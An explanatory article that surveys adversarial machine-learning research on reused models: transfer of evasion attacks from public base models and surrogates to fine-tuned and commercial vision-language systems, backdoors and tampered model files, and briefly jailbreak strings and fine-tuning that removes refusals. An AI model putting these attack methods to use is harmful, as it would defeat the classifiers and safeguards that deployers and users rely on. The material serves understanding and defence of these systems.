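# How evasion attacks and tampered model files carry over to reused machine-learning models

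## How models are reused and where an attacker can intervene

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the program does its task well. Training a capable model from scratch takes more data and computing power than most organizations have, so developers commonly adapt a model that someone else has trained and published to their own purpose. The published model is called a base model, and the adapted one is called a downstream model.

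Reusing models creates a security risk because an attack developed on one model can affect others. An attacker may study a public base model, without altering anything, to find inputs that fool the systems built on it. An attacker may also alter a model's files before other people download them, and their copies will then contain the alteration.

Developers exchange models mainly on model hubs, public sites for uploading and downloading them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest hub.

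### What a model artifact contains

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files, together called the model artifact. The weights take up most of the space. A configuration file records the model's shape, such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. Language models also come with a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes, and often with a chat template, which arranges the turns of a conversation into a single string. Some artifacts include code that runs when the user loads the model, and some file formats can carry code even where the user expects only numbers.

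Most hub pages also have a model card, a description that the uploader writes. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models. A derivative's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives had cards with wording that indicates they were generated automatically. Someone who wants to know what a previous developer did to a model often has little information.

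### From base model to downstream model

The usual way to adapt a base model is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller dataset. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which works only on what earlier layers hand on. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, describe the procedure for a base model with N layers. The developer copies the first N − 1 layers, adds a new final layer with one output for each category in the new task, and then decides how many of the copied layers to freeze. Frozen layers keep the base model's weights exactly. If K is the number of frozen layers, there are three options:

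- K = N − 1. Only the new final layer learns. This suits a task very similar to the original one, and costs no more than training a single-layer network.
- K between 0 and N − 1. The later layers change as well, which helps when the tasks differ more and the developer has more data.
- K = 0. This is full fine-tuning: every weight can change, and the base model serves only as a starting point. It needs the most data and suits tasks far from the original.

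Reusing a trained model can greatly reduce the data needed for a new task. Wang and colleagues started from a public face-recognition model and built a system to recognize 65 people, using ten photographs of each. It was right 93.47% of the time. The same network trained from random weights on the same photographs did little better than guessing.

According to *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey of attacks, the layers that extract features tend to stay close to the base model's even when the developer fine-tunes the whole network. Full fine-tuning is therefore weaker protection than it sounds.

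Developers also make downstream models with little or no training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains without changing the base model's weights. A quantized copy stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for example as 4-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, so that the model can run on smaller machines. A merge combines the weights of two or more parent models. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) measured how common these are among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Quantized models made up 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 1.1% in 2023. Models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes adapters, accounted for 8.8%, and merges for 1.3%.

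These steps can follow one another. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 derivatives of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies came directly from IBM's model. Only two of these eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, yet the family spanned five generations. Some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep. The counts include only relationships that developers declared, so the real families are probably larger.

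An attacker's reach depends on which file in such a family they alter. A change to IBM's own file, made before anyone copied it, could in principle reach all 146 derivatives if it survived each round of training or conversion. A change to one of the thirteen quantized copies would reach only the people who downloaded that copy, though that can still be a lot of people. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for over 22% of downloads in the most recent year of their data. People who download these repackaged models depend on the repackager as well as the original developer.

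### Attacks that change the input

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, the US standards agency, sets out the standard vocabulary for attacks on models. It sorts attacks by what the attacker wants, what they control and how much they know.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at the time of use so that an unmodified model gets it wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have used stickers to make a classifier misread road signs, and printed eyeglass frames to make a face-recognition system take the wearer for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, made with crude methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

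Most research concerns subtler changes, and for these an attacker needs a limit. Otherwise one could "fool" a classifier of cats by handing it a picture of a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget. If *x* is the original input and *x′* the adversarial example, Wang and colleagues write the condition as

*d*(*x′*, *x*) < *P*

where *d* measures the difference between the two inputs and *P* is the budget. There are several ways to measure the difference. Many researchers use the largest change to any single pixel, or the overall geometric distance between the images. Wang and colleagues use a score of visible distortion, which is 0 for identical images and rises toward 1. Success rates measured under different budgets, or with different definitions of *d*, are not directly comparable.

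How an attacker finds an adversarial example depends on their access to the system. With white-box access, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the architecture and weights, and can calculate which small changes to the input will most increase the model's error. With black-box access, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box access falls between the two. For example, the attacker might know the architecture but not the weights.

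An attacker without white-box access to the model they want to fool, called the target model, can compute adversarial examples on a surrogate model and try them on the target. The share that succeed is the transfer success rate. This approach often works, partly because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories.

Reuse gives the attacker a particularly good surrogate. Wang and colleagues assume white-box access to the base model and black-box access to the downstream model, which is realistic for a private system built on a public model. If the downstream developer froze most of the layers, the attacker already has the exact weights of most of the downstream model.

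In a similar attack on language models, attackers can search automatically for strings of text that make an open model comply with forbidden requests, then use the same strings against closed commercial systems. Vassilev and colleagues classify these as "direct prompting attacks" and discuss evasion separately, in their chapter on predictive systems such as classifiers, but the two kinds of attack use closely related search techniques.

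### Attacks that change the model

An attacker poisons a model by interfering with how it is made, either by controlling part of the training data (data poisoning) or by controlling the model's parameters directly (model poisoning). The NIST glossary places both in the training stage, although Vassilev and colleagues also use "model poisoning" for finished malicious models that a supplier passes on to others.

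Two narrower terms are more useful for published models. Weight tampering is an undisclosed or unauthorized change to a model's stored parameters. File tampering is such a change to any other part of the artifact (the configuration, tokenizer, chat template or code).

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | Effect on the artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input | At the time of use | None |
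| Data poisoning | Training examples | Before or during training | The developer's own training produces bad weights |
| Weight tampering | Stored weights | After training, before the user loads the model | Weights differ from what the user expects |
| File tampering | Configuration, tokenizer, template or code | After training, before the user loads the model | Weights may be intact |

The table does not list backdoors because a backdoor is the result of an attack, and an attacker can produce one in more than one way. A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is some pattern or condition. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) gives the example of a face-recognition model trained to identify anyone with a certain facial tattoo as Elon Musk. Such a model can behave normally on all other faces, so ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss the problem.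 Vassilev and colleagues trace the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen category. An attacker with access to the weights can get a similar result without changing the original training data.

An attacker can also tamper with a model without adding a backdoor, for example by making it perform worse or give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a particular question.

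### Two meanings of "transfer"

Researchers say that an attack "transfers" in two largely unrelated situations, when the same input fools a different model and when an altered artifact passes its alteration on to copies and descendants. "Transfer learning", an older name for building one model from another, adds to the confusion. It is clearer to use "transfer" for inputs and "inheritance" for artifacts. Researchers were studying both by 2018. Wang and colleagues published their work on inputs that August, and in October *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) addressed the danger from third-party models themselves.

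A transfer attack requires the attacker to control an input to the target and to have a surrogate model on which to craft adversarial examples. The attacker does not need to break into anything or deceive the developer. The target can be a genuine model, so checking where its files came from will not prevent the attack. However, the attacker must deliver an adversarial example to every system they want to fool.

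For inheritance, the attacker must control the artifact at some point before the victim copies it. They might be its original publisher, a repackager, or an intruder in someone else's account. The altered artifact then spreads as other people download it. Models derived before the alteration are unaffected. If the alteration is a backdoor, its trigger must also appear in an input. The attacker can supply the trigger or choose a phrase that some users will eventually type themselves.

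### Two borderline cases

A universal perturbation is a single small pattern that causes errors when added to most images. It resembles a backdoor trigger because the model classifies an image correctly without the pattern and wrongly with it. But it is an evasion attack, since the attacker exploits a weakness that was already in the finished model and doesn't tamper with the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues note that such patterns also work across different network architectures, which one would not expect of a backdoor planted in one particular file.

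Terminology does not reliably separate backdoor triggers from patterns that fool unaltered models. The NIST glossary uses "functional attack" for both universal perturbations and some backdoor triggers, and researchers use "universal adversarial triggers" for certain text strings found in unaltered language models. The distinction depends on the model's history. If a trusted original is available, one can try the pattern on both copies. If it works only on the suspect copy, that suggests tampering. This comparison fails if the attacker poisoned the original's training data, since both copies then contain the backdoor. Behavior alone may not be enough either. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

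The other case concerns language models that refuse certain requests. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune such a model to stop refusing, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention. Suppose a developer does this and publishes the result under their own name, with a description of the changes. The model may well be dangerous, and publishing it may breach the base model's license, but it is altered rather than tampered with, because people who download it get what the label describes. A license breach should not count as "unauthorized" in this sense. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives carried a different license from their parent, in some cases contrary to the parent's terms, and few people would call all of those tampered.

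Suppose someone uploads the same file and claims it is the original developer's model. That is weight tampering, even though the file is identical in both uploads. Whether a model has been tampered with therefore depends on both its contents and the claim that comes with it, so an inspector needs to know the claim as well as the weights.

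## Why an input that fools one model often fools another

Models that different teams train for the same task often share weaknesses. An adversarial example computed on one model, the surrogate, has a fair chance of fooling another, even when the two started from different random weights and learned from different examples. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, put the usual transfer rate at around 30–70%. A target derived from the surrogate is even easier to fool.

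### Counting successful transfers

Researchers disagree about which examples to count in a transfer success rate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) measures the share of examples fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, also require that both models classified the original image correctly. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, measure the share of all test images that the target gets wrong once altered, whether or not the altered image fooled the surrogate.

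These choices can greatly change the result. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 images, 500 of them fool the surrogate, and 300 of those 500 also fool the target. The transfer success rate is 60% if researchers divide by the 500 images that fooled the surrogate and 30% if they divide by all 1,000. Other researchers report only the target's accuracy or error rate under attack, which is hard to interpret without the same figure for unaltered images.

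In most of the image experiments below, the perturbation budget limits how much the attacker can change each of a pixel's color values, which run from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps per value.

### How much of an attack carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, estimated how much an attack on a surrogate should harm a target. The estimate uses a model's loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss is a vector that shows how fast the loss rises as each part of the input changes, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

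Write *g* for the target's gradient at the original input, *ĝ* for the surrogate's, and *δ* for the change the attacker makes. If the change is small, the target's loss rises by about

*δ* · *g*

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. An attacker who knew *g* would step straight along it. An attacker who has only the surrogate steps along *ĝ* instead. A step of length *ε* in that direction is *δ* = *ε* *ĝ* / ‖*ĝ*‖, where the bars stand for the length of a vector. Putting this into the first expression gives

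rise in the target's loss ≈ *ε* (*ĝ* · *g*) / ‖*ĝ*‖ = *ε* ‖*g*‖ cos *θ*

where *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. With the target itself as the surrogate, the cosine would be 1 and the rise would be *ε*‖*g*‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's effect that carries over to the target.

Suppose two linear models each take 1,000 inputs, multiply each input by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and add up the results to get a score. Their weights have the same sign on 600 inputs and opposite signs on the other 400. An attacker moves every input by *ε* in whichever direction lowers the first model's score. All 1,000 changes lower that score, so it falls by 1,000 × 0.1 × *ε* = 100*ε*. On the second model, 600 changes lower the score and 400 raise it, so it falls by (600 − 400) × 0.1 × *ε* = 20*ε*.

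If both models classify the input correctly by a margin of 0.5, the attacker needs *ε* = 0.005 to fool the first and *ε* = 0.025 to fool the second. The same attack works on both, but the second requires a perturbation five times as large. The ratio of the two effects, 0.2, is also the cosine between the weight vectors. Their dot product is 200 × 0.01 = 2 and each has length √10, so the cosine is 2/10 = 0.2.

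The fraction that carries over equals the cosine exactly here because all the weights are the same size, so moving every input by the same amount is a step along the gradient. With unequal weights and a limit on each pixel, the two would differ somewhat. The derivation also assumes the loss is linear, which is reasonable for small steps or smooth models but less so for large steps on a neural network.

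Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, used several kinds of classifier, and repeated the experiment ten times. As predicted, attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were better aligned. On average, simpler surrogates, whose training had penalized complexity, worked better than complex ones of the same kind. This held even when the surrogate had only a fifth of the training data. A complex model's loss has many local bumps, and an attack can climb a bump that exists only in that model. Complex targets, however, tended to have larger gradients than simple ones of the same kind and were easier to fool.

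An attacker cannot measure the cosine without access to the target, so the formula is better for explaining transfer than for predicting it. It also doesn't explain why separately trained models have aligned gradients. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.03 above or below zero, so chance doesn't explain even the 0.2 in the example.

### Where the alignment comes from

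One explanation is geometric. Tramèr and colleagues looked for perpendicular directions in which they could shift a single image to make a model misclassify it. If each direction must achieve at least a fraction *α* of the gradient's full effect, at most 1/*α*² such directions can exist. An attacker who needs only 15% of the full effect therefore has up to 44 directions to choose from.

In tests on handwritten digits, with changes to each image limited to a Euclidean distance of 5, a simple neural network could be fooled by changes in an average of 44 directions per image. Of these, 25 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, shared far fewer directions. About 15 fooled the first network, and only 2 of those also fooled the second.

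Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image lies from the boundary at which a model changes its answer. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image. An attacker who pushes an image well past the surrogate's boundary should therefore usually cross the target's as well. If the image is only just past the surrogate's boundary, the attack should often fail on the target.

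The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) summarizes another explanation, the proposal by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that vulnerability comes from predictive but fragile features in the data. A feature is any pattern in the input whose strength a model can compute, and it is fragile if a small perturbation can change it a lot. An example would be a faint texture that happens to go with one category. Training rewards a model for using whatever predicts the right answer, so models trained on similar data should learn many of the same fragile features. If so, attacks should transfer between quite different architectures.

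In one experiment, Tramèr and colleagues attacked models without using a surrogate. They shifted each image of a three or seven slightly toward the average image of the other digit, so the attack relied only on averages of the data. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98% to 39%, and an ordinary neural network's from 99% to 43%. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from almost 100% to 76%.

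They also built a case in which transfer fails. They modified a set of images so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and use the sign of the product to tell the digits apart, but a linear model cannot use the pattern. Both models were accurate and easy to fool, but the perturbation that fooled one had no effect on the other. On the unmodified digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the same two types of model. Training on the same data is therefore not enough for transfer, because the models must also learn to use the same features.

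A third line of work compares what happens inside the networks. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, altered images to steer the values in a surrogate's second-to-last layer and checked whether the same images steered that layer in other networks. If so, the networks probably use similar information in similar ways. Ordinary networks overlapped little with one another in this respect, but networks trained to resist very small perturbations overlapped with every ordinary network tested.

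These explanations are largely compatible. Common features in the data could lead to similar internal representations, which would give models some of the same weak directions. The explanations differ on how much architecture should matter, and attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer are a good way to test this.

### Choosing the wrong answer

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on large image classifiers. They easily found untargeted examples that transferred, but targeted examples generated with the methods of the time almost never caused another model to give the chosen label.

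Untargeted attacks transfer between models more easily than targeted ones. In a task with 1,000 categories, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any of the 999 wrong categories, while a targeted attack needs one specific category. The same change to an input may move it out of the "cat" category in two models but into a different category in each.

Springer and colleagues show how much architecture matters for targeted attacks. They assigned a random wrong category to each of 1,000 images, then computed adversarial examples on a standard convolutional network with a budget of 16/255. With their best attack method, 78% of the examples produced the chosen label on one closely related network and 15% on another. Only 3.9% did so on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and 0.4% on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. If transfer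 depended only on the training data, we would not expect such large differences.

### Attacking several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues addressed this problem by computing each example against several surrogates together. For the first time, a large proportion of targeted examples transferred with the chosen label. The examples also fooled Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier whose workings they could not see. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) explains that an example that fools several models is more likely to fool another.

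The gradient calculation shows why. Averaging the surrogates' gradients preserves the parts they have in common, while the parts peculiar to each model tend to cancel. Suppose that every pair of models, including the target, has gradients of equal length with a cosine of *c*. The cosine between the target's gradient and the average of *k* surrogates is then

*c* / √((1 + (*k* − 1)*c*) / *k*)

With *c* = 0.2, one surrogate gives a cosine of 0.2 and four give about 0.32, so the attacker needs roughly a third less budget. Adding more surrogates cannot raise the cosine above √0.2, or about 0.45, because the target has peculiarities that no surrogate shares. Real models will not all be equally similar, and an attacker gains less from adding a surrogate that closely resembles an existing one.

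*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* used four ordinary networks as surrogates, together with other techniques for improving transfer, to create adversarial examples. These fooled eight defended models 82% of the time on average.

### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

The leading defense against evasion is adversarial training. At each step, the developer alters the training images, within a set limit, to raise the model's loss as much as possible, then trains the model on them. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, December 2025) reported that models trained this way also make better surrogates for attackers.

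They adversarially trained 36 architectures with a budget of 2/255 and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer tests, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with a budget of 16/255.

The month before, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) had published a larger comparison, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, with nine attacks and 181 models. They used smaller budgets, 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Their defended models came from a public benchmark and used a range of defenses. The table shows the share of attacked ImageNet images that the target misclassified. The left column gives Awad and colleagues' results,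 converted from accuracy to error rates, and the right column gives Fenaux and colleagues' average over nine attacks, with a mid-ranking defended surrogate.

| Surrogate and target | Budget 16/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard surrogate, standard target | 67.1% | 57.4% |
| Defended surrogate, standard target | 73.4% | 32.4% |
| Standard surrogate, defended target | 51.9% | 30.0% |
| Defended surrogate, defended target | 86.8% | 32.6% |

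Both teams found that a defended surrogate works better than a standard one against a defended target. The advantage is slight at the smaller budget, since the defended targets already got 28.3% of unaltered images wrong. Against standard targets, Awad and colleagues found defended surrogates somewhat better, but Fenaux and colleagues found them much worse. In the latter study, attacks built on defended surrogates barely raised the error rate above the 24.2% that standard targets had without any attack.

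The attack budget probably explains part of the conflict. Awad and colleagues attacked with eight times the budget that their defended models were trained to withstand. A perturbation aimed at sturdy features, such as the shape of an animal's head, may need a budget that large to succeed. They found that their adversarially trained models relied more on such features, though they illustrated this with only a few images.

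The surrogate's robustness may matter too. Springer and colleagues found that slightly robust surrogates worked best against ordinary convolutional networks. Against one such network, the targeted success rate was 46% with a standard surrogate, 77% with a slightly robust one and 56% with a more robust one. Against CLIP, the rate kept rising as the surrogate became more robust, from 0.4% to 11% to 27%. Their explanation is that a very robust surrogate doesn't rely on the fragile features that ordinary models use, so attacks computed on it don't alter those features. However, Fenaux and colleagues found no consistent link between a surrogate's robustness and its usefulness when both the surrogate and the target were defended.

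An attacker may also be able to undo a surrogate's defenses. One of the nine attacks, LGV, continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate before computing adversarial examples on it. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV raised the error rate of standard targets to 95%, while no other attack raised it above 33%. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that the extra training removes much of the surrogate's robustness.

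Developers who publish a defended model may therefore help attackers fool other defended models. Hiding whether a system has defenses offers little protection. In Fenaux and colleagues' analysis, attackers who knew whether a system was defended gained at most about one percentage point.

### From open image encoders to commercial systems

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are now an important target for these attacks. They typically have an image encoder that turns each patch of the image into numbers, a projector that converts those numbers into a form a language model can use, and the language model itself. Developers of commercial systems keep their encoders private, but attackers can download open ones such as CLIP.

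In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested how well open encoders serve as surrogates. The attacker alters an image until the surrogate's encoding of it is far from that of the original, then gives the altered image to the target without having queried the target before. The attack succeeds only if the perturbation also disturbs the target's encoder enough to change what the language model writes.

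Their own method, GDA, starts from a short caption of the image. It finds the regions that match the words in the caption and concentrates the perturbation there. They compared it with earlier attacks on 1,000 photographs and used a vision-language model to judge whether the target's new caption was wrong. These are the success rates for GDA and two of the earlier attacks:

| Target | Surrogates | Attack-Bard | VT-Attack | GDA |
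|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (open) | One CLIP model | 38.4% | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (open) | One CLIP model | 25.0% | 31.4% | 39.0% |
| InternVL3 (open) | One CLIP model | 24.2% | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | Three CLIP models | 45.7% | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Three CLIP models | 36.9% | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | Three CLIP models | 53.3% | 63.7% | 81.7% |

Zhang and colleagues used a stronger attack on the commercial models, with three surrogates and random image transformations, because the basic attack worked less well on them. This may explain why the commercial models look more vulnerable than the open ones. A newer model is not necessarily safer, since GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4o against GDA in the table.

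The comparison used a budget of 8/255, but GDA's formula applies this as an average and allows larger changes in the regions it selects. This may explain part of GDA's lead over the other attacks.

The attacks often failed. Even under the best attack, Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly described about a third of the photographs, and the two GPT models about a fifth. With a single surrogate, most attempts on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 failed. LLaVA, built on a CLIP encoder, was easier to fool. One technique designed for transfer between image classifiers succeeded on only 13.4% of images against InternVL3.

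Zhang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to differences in which parts of an image the models rely on. They compared the most important 20% of patches for CLIP with the most important 20% for LLaVA. The overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches in either set, was 0.112, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.111. Regions chosen with the help of a caption overlapped more, at 0.223, which is why GDA uses them.

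The evidence here for targeted attacks on commercial systems is much thinner. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which cat images altered to make the open model Florence-2 identify dogs had the same effect on GPT-4V. The paper shows successful examples but gives no success rate. It also shows failed attempts to make Florence-2 itself identify an object as one from an unrelated category.

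### Averages and single attempts

All these figures are averages over many images. Katzir and Elovici object that an average is of little use to an attacker for whom failure has serious consequences. For example, they say someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system would not accept an 80% chance of success, because it means a 20% chance of detection. They argue that without access to the target's weights nobody can reliably tell whether a particular adversarial example will transfer, and that researchers have therefore exaggerated the threat.

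To favor the attacker, researchers trained one surrogate and 100 targets on the same handwritten digits, with the same architecture and procedure, so that only the random starting weights differed. They then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images. On average, an example fooled only 8% of the targets, and 2% of the targets gave the same wrong label as the surrogate. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the figures were 36% and 23%.

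They then made matching examples on two CIFAR-10 surrogates that differed only in their starting weights. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the two surrogates led to the same outcome in 27% of cases, or 14% for targeted transfer. Testing an example on one's own copy of a model is evidently a poor way to predict whether it will fool other models.

However, the low success rates are partly due to Katzir and Elovici's choice of attack, which leaves each example very close to the surrogate's boundary. In the linear example above, that is like stopping at *ε* = 0.005 when the second model needs 0.025. Demontis and colleagues note that examples that fool the surrogate with high confidence transfer better, and a real attacker would normally use as much of the budget as possible.

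On the digits, examples made from the same image had similar success rates, while rates varied widely from one image to another. An attacker free to choose the image could therefore pick one whose examples had fooled many models in tests. This may not help against a very different target. When Katzir and Elovici tried the same examples on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, the success rates had a correlation of only 0.24 with those on neural networks. They call predicting transfer "practically impossible", but their results don't fully support that claim because they did not test whether choosing images this way would work against more similar models.

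An attack's average success rate can differ from its chance of working on a particular image. GDA's 80% success rate against GPT-4o could mean that it has about an 80% chance of working on every photograph, or that it nearly always works on four-fifths of photographs and almost never on the rest. In the second case, making a new perturbation of a photograph that failed would rarely help.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker loses by failing. Someone uploading banned images to a website can try again after each failure. At a success rate of 30%, ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. Attempts based on the same image are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but using different images would bring it closer to 97%. The person at the airport can try only once and cannot switch to a different face.

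## Attacking a fine-tuned model through its public base model

Most of the surrogates and targets in the experiments above were trained separately and shared no weights. A downstream model, however, may have the same weights as its public base model in every layer except the last.

### Why shared layers are enough

Wang and colleagues built their 2018 attack on three premises:

1. The base model is public, so an attacker can compute what any of its layers outputs for any image.
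2. The downstream model keeps the first K layers of the base model unchanged.
3. Each later layer receives only what the layer before it passes on.

So if two images produce the same values at layer K, the downstream model must give them the same label, however its developer trained the later layers. An attacker who wants a face-recognition system to mistake one person for another therefore needs a photograph of each person and a copy of the base model, but not the system's own weights or training data.

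The values at layer K are the image's internal representation. Write *T*(*x*) for the base model's representation of an image *x*. The attacker picks a guide image *z* from the category they want the system to output, then searches for an altered image *x′* that minimizes

‖*T*(*x′*) − *T*(*z*)‖ subject to *d*(*x′*, *x*) < *P*

where *P* is the perturbation budget, as before. For an untargeted attack, Wang and colleagues ran this search toward five guide images from different categories and kept the result that came closest to its guide. Each search took about two minutes on one graphics card.

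The match is never perfect, because the budget limits how much the image can change. Fine-tuning adds a second source of error. If the developer also retrained the first K layers, the downstream model has its own representation, *S*(*x*), which differs from *T*(*x*). By the triangle inequality,

‖*S*(*x′*) − *S*(*z*)‖ ≤ ‖*T*(*x′*) − *T*(*z*)‖ + ‖*S*(*x′*) − *T*(*x′*)‖ + ‖*S*(*z*) − *T*(*z*)‖

The first term on the right is the mismatch that the attacker can measure and reduce. The other two are drift, which is how far fine-tuning has moved each image's representation. Drift is zero when the layers are frozen or when a company deploys public weights unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker can't measure it. But the inequality describes the worst case. If fine-tuning moves both representations in the same direction by the same amount, the shifts cancel and the attack works as well as it would without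 fine-tuning.

### The 2018 results

Wang and colleagues built four downstream models, choosing the fine-tuning method that gave the highest accuracy for each task. They attacked test images that the models had classified correctly, pairing each with a randomly chosen guide image.

| Task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
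| Irises (1,000 people) | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers (102 types) | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack worked less well when the developer froze fewer layers, as the argument predicts. But the flower model also had a different architecture, and the perturbation budget varied between tasks, so freezing may not explain the whole difference. The 100% success rate for irises is also less impressive than it looks, because that model was so sensitive to any noise that untargeted attacks succeeded almost every time, whichever layer the attacker imitated.

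For faces, imitating the guide image at layer 13 or later gave targeted success rates above 88%, but imitating it at layer 10 gave only about 1%. Early layers respond to lines and edges, so matching their values means reproducing much of the guide image, which the budget doesn't allow. Later layers discard such detail, so quite different pictures can produce similar values there.

Freezing only the early layers therefore gives some protection against targeted attacks. Later layers are easier for an attacker to imitate than early ones, but fine-tuning has changed them, so they no longer match the public base model. Against the traffic-sign model, attacks succeeded most often when they targeted layer 10, the last frozen layer.

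Wang and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of making images that fool the base model and giving them to the downstream models. Fewer than 0.3% of these images worked, because the developer had replaced the final layer, where the base model draws the boundaries between its categories. Suppose the second-to-last layer outputs two numbers, and the base model's final layer uses the first to tell cats from dogs. A downstream model for flowers might use only the second to tell roses from tulips. An attack that changes only the first number, just enough to make the base model mistake a cat for a dog, would have no effect on the flower model.

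Developers can't always protect themselves by retraining more layers. With 50 photographs per person instead of 90, retraining two more layers of a face-recognition model gave only 19.1% accuracy, compared with 97.69% from training the final layer alone.

### Identifying the base model

So far the attacker has known which base model the target uses. Wang and colleagues also devised a way to find out by sending the target specially made images. It works when the developer trained only the final layer, which computes the score for each category as

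scores(*x*) = *W* *T*(*x*) + *b*

Here *T*(*x*) is the output of the second-to-last layer, and *W* and *b* are weights that the developer trained. For each candidate base model, the attacker makes a "fingerprint" image for which *T*(*x*) is as close to zero as possible. If the target was built on that base model, the first term nearly vanishes and the target returns roughly *b*, whatever *W* is. Otherwise, the scores vary as they would for any other image.

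The test relies on the entries of *b* being almost equal. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when all values are the same, to 1. In seven downstream models, the coefficient for *b* alone was below 0.011, while ordinary test images gave a median of 0.941. Fingerprint images for the right base model gave at most 0.058 on average, and those for a wrong one gave at least 0.443. The method could also distinguish two releases of the same Google model.

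The test used ten fingerprint images per candidate, or 70 queries for seven candidates. The attacker needs the scores for all categories, so a system that returns only its top answer would be harder to identify this way. The test failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose developers had retrained more layers. An attacker who sees the test fail can conclude that the attack will probably work poorly and look for an easier target.

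To test whether the attack was realistic, Wang and colleagues followed the tutorials of three popular machine-learning services and libraries. Google's tutorial trained only the final layer by default. The researchers identified the base model of the resulting flower classifier and fooled the classifier 96.5% of the time. Microsoft's tutorial recommended full fine-tuning, but the attack fooled a model made with its final-layer option 99.4% of the time.

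The third tutorial, which uses the PyTorch library to train a classifier to tell ants from bees, is an exception to the pattern in the table. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when only the final layer was new and 87.4% of the time after full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training was so short and gentle that the weights hardly changed. This classifier was also easier to attack than the one for 102 kinds of flowers, because there was only one wrong answer to aim for.

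### How much survives full fine-tuning

Ban and Dong measured how far the weights of three base models moved during fine-tuning (*Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, 2022). The early layers changed least, probably because they detect edges and textures, which are useful in almost any image task.
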